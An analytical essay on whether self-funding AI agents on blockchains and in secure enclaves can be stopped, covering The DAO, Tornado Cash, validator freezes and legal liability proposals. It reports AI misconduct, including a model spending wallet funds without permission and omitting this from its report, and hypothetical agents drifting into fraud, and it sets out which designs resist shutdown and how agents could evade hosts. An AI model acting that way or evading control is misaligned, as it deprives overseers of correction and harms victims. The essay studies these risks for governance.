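The developers had time to respond because the contract's rules held the stolen ether in an offshoot of the fund for about a month. They first proposed that miners, who did the job of today's validators, should refuse any transaction that touched the money. They dropped this plan when researchers noticed that attackers could overload the miners with transactions that took a lot of computation to check but incurred no fee when rejected.

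On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, most of the network switched to new software that moved the ether into a refund contract. Those who objected kept running the old software, and their version of the blockchain survives as Ethereum Classic. Because enough people agreed on a different record of who owned what, nobody needed to alter The DAO's code or obtain the thief's key.

Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, write that blockchain accounts "can never be frozen" and that nobody can halt or reverse a transaction. They also mention stablecoin freezes and Ethereum's reversal of The DAO theft, so the claim is too strong even by their own account. It is much closer to the truth as a description of what usually happens on Ethereum. In February 2025 thieves stole about 1.5 billion dollars in ether from the exchange Bybit,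 roughly 30 times the value of The DAO theft when it happened. Some people called for another reversal, but it didn't happen. The DAO's ether was still in one place, whereas Bybit's was soon moving through exchanges and other contracts, so undoing the theft would have undone the trades of uninvolved people.

Ethereum's users are very unlikely to rewrite the ledger to stop an agent, unless it has done enormous damage and left the money where a rewrite could easily recover it. The money taken from The DAO was locked in place for weeks, which gave users time to agree on a rewrite. An agent that spends its money every day is more like the Bybit thieves, who quickly moved what they stole.

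### Tornado Cash: what sanctions could reach

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hide where money came from. Many people deposit the same amount into a shared pool. Each can later withdraw that amount to a fresh address, using a zero-knowledge proof to show that they made one of the deposits without revealing which one. In 2020 the developers gave up the ability to change the main contracts, in a procedure that involved more than a thousand volunteers.

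The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, making it illegal for Americans to use. Circle froze the USDC in its contracts, GitHub took down its code, the main gateway companies blocked requests to it, and its website went offline. Chainalysis found that deposits fell by 68 per cent in the first 30 days. But the contracts kept working, and people could still reach them through other gateways or copies of the website. By early 2024, deposits were rising strongly again, although the sanctions were still in force.

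Some of the companies that help assemble Ethereum's blocks also began to leave out transactions that involved sanctioned addresses. At the peak, in November 2022, nearly four in five blocks came through such companies. This had surprisingly little effect, for a reason that simple arithmetic makes clear. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so if only a fifth of blocks accept a transaction, it waits an average of

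12 ÷ 0.2 = 60 seconds

If 99 per cent of blocks excluded a transaction, its average wait would still be only 20 minutes. To keep it out for good, a majority of validators would have to reject every block that contained it, including blocks made by others, which they never did with Tornado Cash transactions.

A US appeals court ruled on 26 November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning smart contracts that nobody can own, control or keep others from using. The law let the Treasury block "property", and the court held that such contracts are not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025.

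Prosecutors could still reach the developers. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev two days after the sanctions began, and in May 2024 a court sentenced him to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. According to the Dutch judiciary's statement *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (Rechtspraak, 2024), criminals had laundered $1.2 billion in ether from 36 thefts through the contracts. Pertsev said the design made it impossible to prevent abuse, but the court replied that he could have built in a way to act against it. He left detention in early 2025 to prepare an appeal. The DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for cryptocurrency developers, reports in *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026) that the court had not yet set a date and that a hearing was hoped for in 2027.

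In New York, a jury convicted Roman Storm, another founder, on 6 August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jury couldn't agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions (Mayer Brown, *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict*, 2025). A retrial on those two charges is scheduled for 26 April 2027 (The Block, *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027*, 2026). In August 2026 the judge still had not ruled on Storm's September 2025 request for an acquittal.

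None of this switched off the contracts, and Pertsev's lawyer said in 2026 that people were still using them. Hu and Rong treat the case as the model of an incapacitation gap, because imprisoning Pertsev did not affect the running system. That is a fair description of the code but less so of the service, since they also cite research showing that use fell sharply once intermediaries complied with the sanctions.

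The case is weaker evidence about AI agents than it first appears, because pressure that only reduced the use of Tornado Cash could shut down an agent. Tornado Cash has no hosting bill. Its users pay the network fees, and the validators run its code along with everyone else's, so it could go unused for a year and still work. An agent that lost two-thirds of its customers would probably run out of money, and one that lost its host would stop at once.

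### Validators that freeze stolen money

Intervention has been much faster on other blockchains than on Ethereum. On 22 May 2025 a thief took about 220 million dollars from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Within hours, Sui's validators began to ignore transactions from the thief's addresses, which trapped about 160 million dollars. The other 60 million or so had already been moved to Ethereum. Over the following week, validators and token holders voted by a large majority to change the software so that the trapped money could be moved without the thief's signature.

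Sui's design makes such a freeze easier than Ethereum's does. At the time, a Sui transaction needed signatures from validators with two-thirds of the staked tokens, so those with just over a third could block it by refusing to sign. On Ethereum, one willing validator can include a transaction that most of the others have left out.

Some networks give emergency powers to a small group. Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, has a 12-member Security Council that can use such powers if nine members agree. In April 2026 the council froze more than 30,000 ether, worth about $70 million, linked to a theft from the project KelpDAO.

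An intervention can also harm bystanders. In December 2025, an attacker created counterfeit tokens on the Flow blockchain, and its validators halted the network. The foundation behind Flow then proposed to erase several hours of transactions. Companies that move tokens between blockchains objected that this would give some customers their money twice and leave others without it. The foundation dropped the plan and restricted the affected accounts instead.

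These cases are strong evidence that a blockchain's validators can act against a particular address. But each involved an obvious theft, a known address and a large sum to recover. An agent that sent spam or gave bad financial advice would be a much less likely target. An agent could also split its savings between several blockchains. And a freeze affects only the agent's money, so a machine it had already paid for would keep running until the lease ended.

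### Fewer agents, or none?

Qu and colleagues consider the objection that cloud companies, platforms and governments will prevent self-sovereign agents. They reply that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". An agent can spread across companies and countries, and with its own wallet it doesn't need any one sponsor.

Qu and colleagues are probably right, but their claim is modest. It would be true even if the authorities stopped 99 out of 100 such agents. It therefore doesn't help someone who wants to stop a particular agent judge whether that agent will survive.

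Besides reducing the number of agents, control can make an agent that pays its own way unprofitable. The planning-notice agent described earlier makes 75 cents a day. If hosts expelled it once a week, and each move cost it six dollars in set-up costs and missed sales, moving would cost it about 86 cents a day. It would eventually run out of money, even if nobody found all its hosts or seized its wallet.

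Qu and colleagues also argue that rare agents could still matter, comparing them to early malware, botnets and blockchains, which began on the fringe and had lasting effects. But those systems became important by spreading, and central control would limit the spread of agents. The argument is stronger for an agent that could do great harm alone, such as one very good at breaking into computers.

### Verdicts

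| Kind of agent | Can one party stop it? | Can a group stop it? | Is anyone likely to do so in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a wallet on an ordinary cloud | Yes | Yes | Yes, once somebody notices a problem |
| Enclave agent tied to one machine | Yes, the host | Yes | Yes, if somebody can find the machine |
| Enclave agent that changes hosts but relies on one closed model | Yes, the model company | Yes | Probably |
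| Enclave agent that changes hosts, runs an open-weight model and holds ether | Only if one party controls its key service or software | Yes, in principle | Doubtful without a coordinated effort |
| Population of copies on many machines | No, unless the copies share a supplier | Probably, but some may return | Only if removal outpaces copying |
| Fixed smart contract | No | Yes, by changing the blockchain's rules | Very unlikely |

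The agent in the fourth row comes closest to what people mean by "unstoppable". No public evidence shows that such an agent has supported itself for long. Spore.fun's agents have some of its properties, but Phala and X could each do them serious harm. A group could stop even an agent with all of them by cutting off its hosts and key service at the same time. This would be difficult because companies in several countries would have to act within the few minutes the agent needs to move.

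In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a network of computers infected with copies of the same malware. They later used the servers to send out an update that removed the malware, but Emotet was back by November. A population of self-funding agents might not have central servers to seize. However, Emotet had criminals who wanted to rebuild it, and agents without such people behind them would have to recover by themselves.

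In practice, people almost never stop fixed smart contracts. This matters for AI agents because they can create them. Marino and Juels imagine an owner telling an agent to increase its holdings, which the agent does by launching a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Even if the owner switches the agent off the next day, the contract can go on taking money from new victims for years.

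## Whether such environments should be built

Some builders see it as an advantage that an agent is hard to stop, because this also keeps people from interfering with an honest one.

### What the builders wanted

For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience deploying agents on blockchains or in enclaves, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Five developed or founded decentralised computing services. The others included researchers, a game developer, the creator of a social app and an investor. They also analysed ten public recordings, eight of them from a 2025 Ethereum summit where Buterin spoke.

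The team found its interviewees by writing to known developers and asking them to recommend others, so many probably have contacts in common. Most also had a professional stake in the technology. The study is therefore good evidence of why people build these agents, but it hardly shows whether users want them.

The developers' main motive was distrust of people. One said that AI systems "are not going to trick people like humans do". Another said investors trust an agent that holds its own keys because no person can suddenly sell off its tokens. A third wanted proof that nobody could hijack an agent after the public had deposited money with it. The creator of the social app valued an agent's ability to keep carrying out a group's policy while members come and go.

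The interviewees disagreed about what they had built. One pointed out that the models and most of the agents' conversations were still on centralised platforms. A developer who called self-sovereignty "the next level" after autonomy also offered customers a way to govern an agent's updates by a single key, several people's signatures or a vote, so people can still change some "self-sovereign" agents.

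The hardest dilemma was whether to include a kill switch. Without one, nobody can correct a faulty agent. But Hu and colleagues argue that whoever holds the switch has the central control the design was meant to remove. One developer added that it is very difficult to prove that an agent has shut down for good.

Spore.fun's developers added a switch that stops the server from running an agent if the market value of the agent's token falls for two weeks. The switch responds to popularity rather than harm, so an agent that committed fraud successfully would keep running.

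### Unstoppable, or only impossible to alter in secret?

Builders and their supporters make four main arguments for such environments. Most of them need much less than an agent that nobody can stop.

An agent that nobody can tamper with can make promises strangers can rely on. Suppose an agent judges a translation contest, and 100 people each pay 10 dollars to enter. They need to know that the organiser can't take the 1,000 dollars or quietly change the judging rules. An enclave and a smart contract can largely prevent both. If the contract refunds everyone when the organiser stops the agent, the organiser doesn't profit from stopping it.

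Insurance is a harder case. A farmer pays an agent 50 dollars for a policy that pays 1,000 dollars if the harvest fails. The policy is worthless if the people who would bear the loss can stop the agent after a drought and refund the 50 dollars. The farmer needs an agent that no interested party can stop, but the policy would still hold its value if people with no money at stake could stop it.

The second argument is that users need protection from an operator who might steal from them, censor them or close the service. Protection from theft requires only that the operator can't reach the agent's key. Users are safe from closure if anybody can restart the approved software from a backup. Qu and colleagues add that account bans and policy changes threaten developers' profits, so developers gain from agents that don't depend on one platform. But some of those bans protect other people.

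Government censorship is the strongest argument for an agent that nobody can stop. A dictatorship could threaten every known operator and everyone who shares control of the agent's off switch, so an agent that finds and translates banned news would be safest if none of them could shut it down. But a storage network can preserve banned articles without an agent that has its own money and goals, and the infrastructure that protects a translation agent would protect a fraudulent one just as well.

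Many supporters also argue that AI should not depend on a few companies, and Buterin agrees. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* reports that he warned about a closed race to build superintelligence and argued for wider access to open-weight models. In EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, published in December 2026, he argues that safety should not rest on one laboratory with a decisive lead. None of this requires an unstoppable agent, because somebody who runs an open-weight model on a home computer does not depend on the large companies to run it and can still switch it off.

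The last argument is that open experiment is valuable. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) reports that Sigil Wen, who created Conway's Automaton, considers it safer to build such agents in public, where a community can watch them, than in private. Bankless reports a similar defence from Nader Dabit, a technology executive, who said most progress in cryptocurrency came from people who released something odd before anyone understood why it mattered.

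Publishing an agent's code doesn't reveal how the agent behaves. Safety researchers would want to know which ways of earning money were working, but Wen would not say, arguing that successful agents, like human traders, keep their methods to themselves. Researchers also learn more from an experiment they can pause and repeat. Bankless would like to see more projects like Automaton, but in controlled settings.

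### Marino and Juels's routes to harm

Marino and Juels ask what changes when an agent has cryptocurrency instead of a bank account. They identify four properties of blockchains: sovereignty (no bank or government controls payments), immutability (payments and contracts are permanent), pseudonymity (the record shows addresses instead of names) and trustless transactions (strangers can rely on a contract to pay). Together these create three "vectors" of harm.

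| Vector | Properties behind it | What a harmful agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Sovereignty and immutability | Steal money or publish a fraudulent contract, with no bank to block or reverse it |
| Anonymity | Pseudonymity | Save up for a cyberattack through trades that look like anyone else's |
| Automaticity | Trustless transactions | Offer a reward for a crime, which the contract pays even if the agent has since stopped |

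A harmful agent's suppliers needn't be criminals, since somebody who rents out computers through a smart contract may not know that the customer is an agent, let alone a harmful one. Marino and Juels also warn that pseudonymity could prevent researchers from measuring how much harm agents do, because it makes an agent's transactions hard to tell from a person's.

Their paper sets out the main replies. Exchanges can identify customers who swap tokens for ordinary money, investigators can trace payments on a public ledger, and some contracts include an "escape hatch" that lets people intervene. Better training may also make harmful agents rare. These measures limit the danger, though identifying customers at exchanges is less effective against an agent that earns and spends only in tokens.

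Another objection is that people already use cryptocurrency for fraud, money laundering and pyramid schemes. Marino and Juels mainly compare agents that use cryptocurrency with agents that use banks, so they show less about what agents add to the crimes people already commit. Agents most clearly add harm that no person intended, such as the pyramid scheme Marino and Juels describe.

An ordinary agent on a normal cloud server can publish a fraudulent contract just as easily as an unstoppable one, so banning unstoppable agents would not prevent such harms. But the owner of an ordinary agent can at least stop it from committing another fraud. Marino and Juels want researchers to develop tests and safeguards, preferably before agents get access to cryptocurrency, but they don't propose a ban.

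### Buterin's objection to Automaton

On 17 February 2026 Wen announced "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". Buterin replied two days later that "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs is not a good thing". ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reproduces part of his post.

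The phrase seems to refer to how far an AI system can go before people judge the result and correct it. Someone who approves each email can catch a mistake within a minute, while someone who reads a weekly report may catch it only after hundreds of emails have gone out. If an agent has no owner, perhaps nobody is checking.

Buterin thought that the immediate result would be "slop" instead of solutions to people's problems, and that the later danger was far greater. CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* quotes his warning that, once AI is powerful enough, such projects maximise the risk of "an irreversible anti-human outcome". He had expressed a similar view in August 2025, when he wrote that giving people more ways to steer AI was "better for safety", according to MyToken's *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models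 and Neurotech Integration*.

Buterin also objected that Automaton wasn't sovereign, because it relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also relied on Wen, who told TBPN Digest that agents were using up $1,000 of server credit within minutes and that he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. The warning concerns what such projects lead to, so it still applies even though an agent that depends on so many people is easy to stop. Automaton's developers already offered Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, alongside the closed ones.

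The best reply on Wen's behalf is that customers provide feedback. An agent that must earn its living needs paying customers, and they stop paying if its work is useless. This answers the complaint about slop better than it answers the warning, because customers judge only what they receive. An advertiser may be happy with an agent that sends a million unwanted messages, while the people who receive them have no say. And if an agent's customers are other agents, a sale may involve no human judgement.

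### When crime pays better

Qu and colleagues worry that an agent built to maintain its income may discover that illegal work pays more. It might begin with honest marketing, find that misleading messages bring in more money, and gradually move to phishing. It could also hire people for work it can't do itself. Websites such as RentaHuman already let agents pay people for physical tasks, and Qu and colleagues imagine an agent using such workers to distribute drugs.

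*Automaton*, Conway Research's public description of its project, lists three laws meant to address part of this problem. Each agent passes them on to its copies. The first law forbids harm, deception and theft, and an agent must "accept death" rather than break it. The second allows an agent to earn money only through honest work that others choose to pay for.

These rules are better than none, and a well-trained model would probably follow them most of the time. But in the same description, an agent that is nearly out of money is "seeking any path to revenue". Anyone can also copy the open-source code and remove the rules. Qu and colleagues expect good training to reduce the danger substantially, but not to eliminate it when the pressure to earn lasts for years.

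Copying makes the problem worse, even if no agent changes its behaviour. Suppose 95 honest agents double every 60 days, while five dishonest ones earn more and double every 30 days. After 300 days there are 95 × 2⁵ = 3,040 honest agents and 5 × 2¹⁰ = 5,120 dishonest ones, so the dishonest share has risen from 5 to 63 per cent. Hosts could reverse this by removing dishonest agents faster, but they would have to recognise them first.

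Lawful earning can also harm people. Qu and colleagues expect cheap agents to push down freelancers' pay, especially for routine programming. Agents owned by companies would do the same, so this is an objection to automation in general. Their concern specific to ownerless agents is that one could employ people merely to keep itself running, which reverses the usual idea that AI should serve human welfare.

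### A mistaken goal that nobody can correct

An agent can do harm without breaking any rule its developer wrote. Marino and Juels give the example of an agent told to maximise reposts on X, which might learn that abusive posts spread fastest. On an ordinary server, the owner would notice the abuse and rewrite the goal, but in an environment that shuts the owner out, the agent would keep posting abuse.

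Attackers can also mislead an agent with a sound goal. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees said people filled a Spore.fun agent's X feed with posts about "Betty's token" until the agent treated the token as its own. An operator could delete the false memory. Experience alone may not fix such faults, because today's agents usually store feedback as notes without updating the underlying model.

Hu and colleagues describe a paradox in which people remove the need to trust an operator but have to trust a model that makes mistakes. Several interviewees wanted some human control for this reason. One suggested human "counselors" who could veto risky actions, and another suggested a group that could freeze an agent.

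Giving the kill switch to a group considerably weakens the kill-switch dilemma. Suppose nine people hold keys and any five can pause the agent, but none can change it or take its money. If each person has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least five are corrupt is about 0.09 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single keyholder. The group may also be easier to reach. If each member has a 70 per cent chance of answering within an hour, the chance that at least five do is about 90 per cent. These figures hold only if the members act independently, which they may not do if they are friends or if one government can threaten them all.

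### Would such agents appear anyway?

Wen expects agents to outnumber people eventually. Qu and colleagues predict only that some self-sovereign agents will appear, whatever regulators do. Some developers will build them for profit, and others as experiments, out of ideology or with malicious intent. Legal threats have little effect on people who release software anonymously. Qu and colleagues say they are not advocating such agents and want governments to prepare for them.

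It is plausible that such agents will appear whatever anyone does, but that doesn't justify building one. Suppose ten will appear next year, each causing 100,000 dollars of damage on average. Someone who releases an eleventh adds roughly another 100,000 dollars. The existence of the other ten justifies releasing it only if it replaces a worse agent or helps people control the rest.

Wen tries to meet that condition by arguing for openness so that, if these agents are coming, defenders see early and fairly weak versions first. But a free template with a simple installation command also makes it easier for careless or malicious people to release agents of their own. Testing in a closed environment would give defenders much of the same knowledge without releasing more agents.

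Buterin accepts that rapid progress in AI will happen whatever any one person does, but he reaches the opposite conclusion to Wen's, which is that people should try "to choose its direction" instead of speeding it up. Ten days before the exchange with Wen, he criticised similar reasoning about artificial general intelligence. RNWY's *Vitalik Buterin Says the AI Agent Economy Needs Reputation Infrastructure* (2026) quotes him describing it as doing what "someone else will do anyway two months later".

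### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about whether people or models are the greater danger. Somebody who has lost money to a dishonest operator may reasonably prefer an agent that no operator can tamper with. But an enclave that stops an operator from cheating doesn't make the model honest, and AI systems do sometimes trick people. In June 2026, an OpenAI model spent money from a wallet without permission and left this out of its report.

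The sides also disagree about whether anyone can be trusted with the power to shut an agent down. If some group can be, builders can get nearly everything they want from an agent that the group can stop but nobody can secretly alter. If every possible group is open to threats or bribes, builders have to choose between the risk that someone will abuse that power and the risk of an agent that nobody can correct. The risk of an agent that nobody can correct seems much harder to justify when the agent runs a contest or an insurance policy, but the choice is closer when it publishes banned news.

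Finally, some supporters treat an agent's independence as good in itself. Conway Research complains that people have built minds that can think for themselves but have "not let them act for themselves". On this view, an off switch is bad even if nobody misuses it. Buterin's concern is people's freedom. "The point of ethereum is to set us free," he wrote, in a passage quoted by EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*. Conway Research gives no argument that an Automaton has interests of its own, and the Automaton's design fits poorly with that idea, because the creator may audit every change the agent makes to itself and the agent stops when it can't pay.

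## Who answers for harm when no one is in charge

Stopping a harmful agent does not repay people who have already lost money to it. Suppose an agent charges a 1 per cent fee to send customers' stablecoins to their relatives abroad, and an error in its memory makes it send 20,000 dollars to a stranger. The customers want somebody to repay them and, if the agent keeps making the same mistake, somebody to stop it.

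### Two gaps

In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong describe two ways the law could fail these customers. In an accountability gap, nobody can identify a person or organisation responsible for the agent. In an incapacitation gap, the authorities can find a responsible person, but nothing they do to that person stops the agent.

It may be impossible to find anyone to answer for an agent's harm even when someone can shut the agent down, and it may be impossible to shut it down even when someone can be held responsible. If an anonymous developer runs a money-transfer agent on one rented server, the customers may never find the developer, but the hosting company can switch the agent off. In the case of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, a Dutch court sentenced a developer to prison, but the smart contracts kept running.

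Philosophers have long discussed harms that are hard to blame on anyone, because many people contributed a little or because a learning system did something its makers couldn't foresee. Those cases still involve people who might be blamed or excused. Hu and Rong claim that with a decentralised agent, there may be no such people.

They trace both gaps to how regulation normally works, with an authority telling somebody what to do and penalising them if they don't. Licences and safety assessments before a launch work this way, as do fines afterwards. This approach depends on four conditions.

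| Condition | What it requires | How the money-transfer agent could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | There is somebody to instruct or punish | An anonymous developer launched it |
| Detectability | Regulators can see whether anyone is breaking the rules | It runs in an enclave that even the machine's owner can't inspect |
| Jurisdiction | Some authority has power over the person responsible | Its developer, host and customers are in different countries, and it can move |
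| Responsiveness | That person understands the order and can change the agent by obeying it | The developer wants to help but has given up the right to change the software |

The argument is probably weakest on detectability, because an enclave hides an agent's reasoning but not its effects. The customers know their money is missing, and the blockchain records where it went, which is better evidence than many fraud victims have. Anyone who sues a foreign business already faces problems of jurisdiction, though an agent that moves between countries in minutes makes them worse.

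Identifiability and responsiveness are harder to restore. Hu and Rong mention courts that let claimants deliver legal papers to an anonymous wallet by sending it a blockchain token. This may tell the wallet's holder about the case, but it doesn't reveal who the holder is. Penalties also can't make developers use a power they no longer have.

### There is usually somebody

One objection is that real agents still have identifiable people behind them. The creators of Truth Terminal, Spore.fun and Automaton used their real names. Qu and colleagues expect early developers to take a share of their agents' income. Those payments leave a public trail, and if the developers swap the tokens for dollars, the exchange will usually know their names.

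Agents also have suppliers, but in *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong conclude that accountability "systematically evaporates" because each supplier has a good reason not to answer for the agent. A cable company, for example, is no more responsible for what it carries than a highway authority is for where drivers go.

A host that couldn't have known an agent was faulty may owe the victims nothing for harm already done, but a court can still order it to stop serving the agent. Suppliers can therefore help close an incapacitation gap even when they do little to close an accountability gap. Compensation might come instead from developers and people who profit from the agent.

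For today's agents, the objection seems right, and accountability gaps are probably much rarer than Hu and Rong's framework suggests. The objection is less convincing for an agent that someone releases anonymously without taking any of its income, or for one that outlives its owner.

### What a court could do now

Courts don't treat software as a legal person, so victims have to sue whoever made, launched or ran it. Qu and colleagues cite a Florida lawsuit brought against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the product liability claims. That ruling only let the case continue, but it shows that a court may be willing to treat an AI system as a product.

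Product liability makes the seller of a defective product pay for harm even if the seller was careful, but it fits the money-transfer agent badly. In the United States it mainly covers injuries and property damage, so customers who have lost only money would usually need another kind of claim. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software but excludes purely financial losses and free open-source software supplied outside a business.

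To prove negligence, the customers would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, acted carelessly and so caused the loss. Qu and colleagues point out that this gets harder as an agent changes its strategies and makes modified copies, because it may no longer behave like the one the developer released. The customers' best reply may be that the launch itself was careless. A developer takes an obvious risk by releasing an agent that handles other people's money, expecting it to change and keeping no way to correct it.

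Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reprints the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan that tests five legal doctrines: agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability. Rajagopalan applies each to agents that one firm builds and runs, agents with a known developer and a separate, known deployer, and agents with no identifiable developer or deployer. All five fail in the third case, even strict liability, which requires no proof of fault but still needs a defendant.

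### Who is the operator?

The money-transfer agent may be breaking US financial law even before it causes any harm. A money transmitter must register with the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and check for money laundering. Running an unlicensed money transmitting business is a crime.

Allen and colleagues explain that FinCEN's 2013 guidance treats "exchangers" and "administrators" of virtual currency as money transmitters, but not "users". An agent that earns stablecoins by selling planning notices and spends them on servers looks like a user. An agent that accepts funds from one person and sends them to another is doing what the rules are meant to cover.

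Under FinCEN's 2019 guidance, if a program running on a blockchain transmits money, its rules for money transmitters can apply to the program, to its owners or operators, or to both. Writing the software doesn't by itself make someone a money transmitter, but using it to run a transfer business does. Since a program can't be imprisoned, enforcement depends largely on who counts as its operator.

A developer who collects the fee and controls updates is the obvious candidate for the agent's operator. A developer who has given up both looks more like the author of a program that other people use. The machine's owner supplies only computing power, and the rules exempt companies that merely provide network services to a money transmitter. People who vote on the agent's updates might count as operators if they actually control it. The agent may have no operator at all, even though a company offering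 the same service would need to register. The unfinished case against Roman Storm of Tornado Cash may clarify how much control makes a developer an operator.

### Making the agent pay

If nobody else can pay for the harm, the agent itself might be able to. Qu and colleagues suggest giving agents a limited legal personality so that victims can sue them, courts can fine them, and the law can require them to post a bond or buy insurance. An agent could have this status without having human rights. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* similarly treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, and suggests that one use of it is to create a target for sanctions.

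The bond or insurance matters because an agent can't lose more than it owns. Suppose an agent owns 1,000 dollars and has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing 100,000 dollars of harm. The expected harm is 1,000 dollars a year, but the agent's own expected loss is only 10 dollars. A safety check that costs 200 dollars a year and halves the risk would prevent 500 dollars of expected harm but save the agent only 5 dollars.

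With compulsory insurance for the full 100,000 dollars, the premium would be at least 1,000 dollars, and the check would reduce it by about 500 dollars. The agent would then have a good reason to pay for the check, provided the insurer could verify that the agent was using it. Many small agents couldn't afford such a premium. The planning-notice agent makes only about 274 dollars a year, though its risks are presumably much lower.

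Insurance can compensate people harmed by an agent even if nobody finds its developer, because the insurer pays. But cancelling the policy doesn't stop the agent unless its suppliers refuse uninsured customers.

Legal personality could also help people avoid responsibility. Qu and colleagues warn that a developer might deliberately leave an agent to take the blame. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that limited liability already encourages companies to take risks at other people's expense, and that extending it to AI would make this worse. It adds that agents can trade on behalf of people without being legal persons. In the abstract on Marginal Revolution, Rajagopalan notes that the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but always through human officeholders whom a court could question and replace. An agent given legal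 personality alone would have no such officeholder.

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personality to AI, animals and features of the environment. These laws block the proposal to give AI limited personality there. They probably don't prevent an AI system from running a company, because the company is then the legal person.

### A company with no members

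The legal scholar Shawn Bayern proposed a way to do that in 2014, using a limited liability company (LLC):

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member, which is roughly the same as its owner.
2. The company's operating agreement states that the company will do whatever a certain program decides.
3. The person leaves, and the program's decisions continue to bind the company.

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2021) argues that this shows anyone can give an algorithm legal personality. Other scholars are less sure, because a model statute that many states have followed dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members. These scholars disagree about whether an operating agreement can override that rule. Two companies that own each other might avoid the problem.

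The arrangement only partly closes the accountability gap. A US company must name someone to receive court papers, so the money-transfer customers could sue and claim whatever the company owned, but they would have no owner or director to question. The incapacitation gap would stay open, because a state can dissolve the company without affecting the software or its private key. LoPucki also warns that governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and that a company can move to a more lenient state.

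### The algorithmic corporation

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the "algorithmic corporation" or "A-corp", a company with human owners and AI managers. The owners' names would be on a public record. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and an agent's act would legally count as the company's only with that certificate. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on narrower powers to other agents, such as permission to spend $50 on data.

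The proposal addresses two problems of identity. "Thin" identity connects an agent's act to a human. If the money-transfer agent signed its contracts with an A-corp's certificate, customers could look up the A-corp's owners, who might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the loss. "Thick" identity separates one agent from another, so that the agent that did the harm is the one penalized. Telling agents apart is hard when a single job involves dozens of short-lived copies and several companies' models.

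Arbel and colleagues expect financial pressure on A-corps to settle where one AI agent ends and another begins, and don't try to settle it themselves. Every agent needs computing power, and the A-corp would own it. A manager that shares its certificate carelessly could lose everything to a subordinate with other goals, so it has a reason to check whom it trusts. A-corps that trust the wrong agents would run out of money. Those that survive should behave like single agents with stable goals, and should avoid harm because damages would leave them with less to spend on those goals.

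This prediction about coherence is reasonable, but coherent goals can still be unlawful. An A-corp that was good at hiding the harm it caused would also survive.

Hu and Rong accept that the A-corp responds to the accountability gap, but they object that punishing the owners doesn't stop an agent running in an enclave on somebody else's machine. The owners might become a "moral crumple zone", people who take the blame for a system they barely control.

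*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), by the scholars who proposed the A-corp, argues that a court can confiscate the assets in the company's name, including its computing power. This is a partial answer. It works if the A-corp uses a bank and an ordinary cloud company, but if the A-corp holds ether with a key that only an enclave can use, the court can declare that the ether belongs to the victims and still be unable to move it. Legislators could require A-corps to keep their assets within a court's reach, which would close the incapacitation gap for agents that register.

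Other agents could stay outside the system. Arbel and colleagues expect business partners to insist on a certificate, because nobody can sue an agent without an A-corp. That is plausible for a large contract, but a seller who collects one cent in advance for some data has little reason to ask for a certificate. Arbel and colleagues agree that voluntary adoption won't be enough, and they want registration compulsory in fields such as finance and healthcare.

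Argentina's government proposed a looser version on 29 May 2026, when it sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. The companies would pay for harm their agents cause out of their own assets and would have to include "Automatizada" in their names. A post on CLS Blue Sky Blog criticizes the bill for lacking a registry of agents, certificates and disclosure of owners, so a victim might not be able to tell which company's agent was at fault. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected more broadly that corporate personhood would give AI access to financial and political systems.

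A Senate committee returned to the bill in August, according to Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*. About a week later, the government backed down and agreed that these companies must name a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). In late September, iProfesional's *Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin empleados y genera alerta* (2026) still described a proposal to give legal standing to AI systems that operate without human intervention.

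### Liability that follows the people

Qu and colleagues would give agents limited legal personality but still hold liable the people who help launch an agent or profit from it, especially if they left out safeguards the law required. A developer couldn't escape liability by giving the agent its own wallet and abandoning it.

Of these proposals, continuing liability does the most to prevent an incapacitation gap. A developer who will be liable for an agent's mistakes for the next ten years has a strong reason to keep some way of stopping it, or to make sure someone else has one. Continuing liability can't, however, stop an agent that is already out of control.

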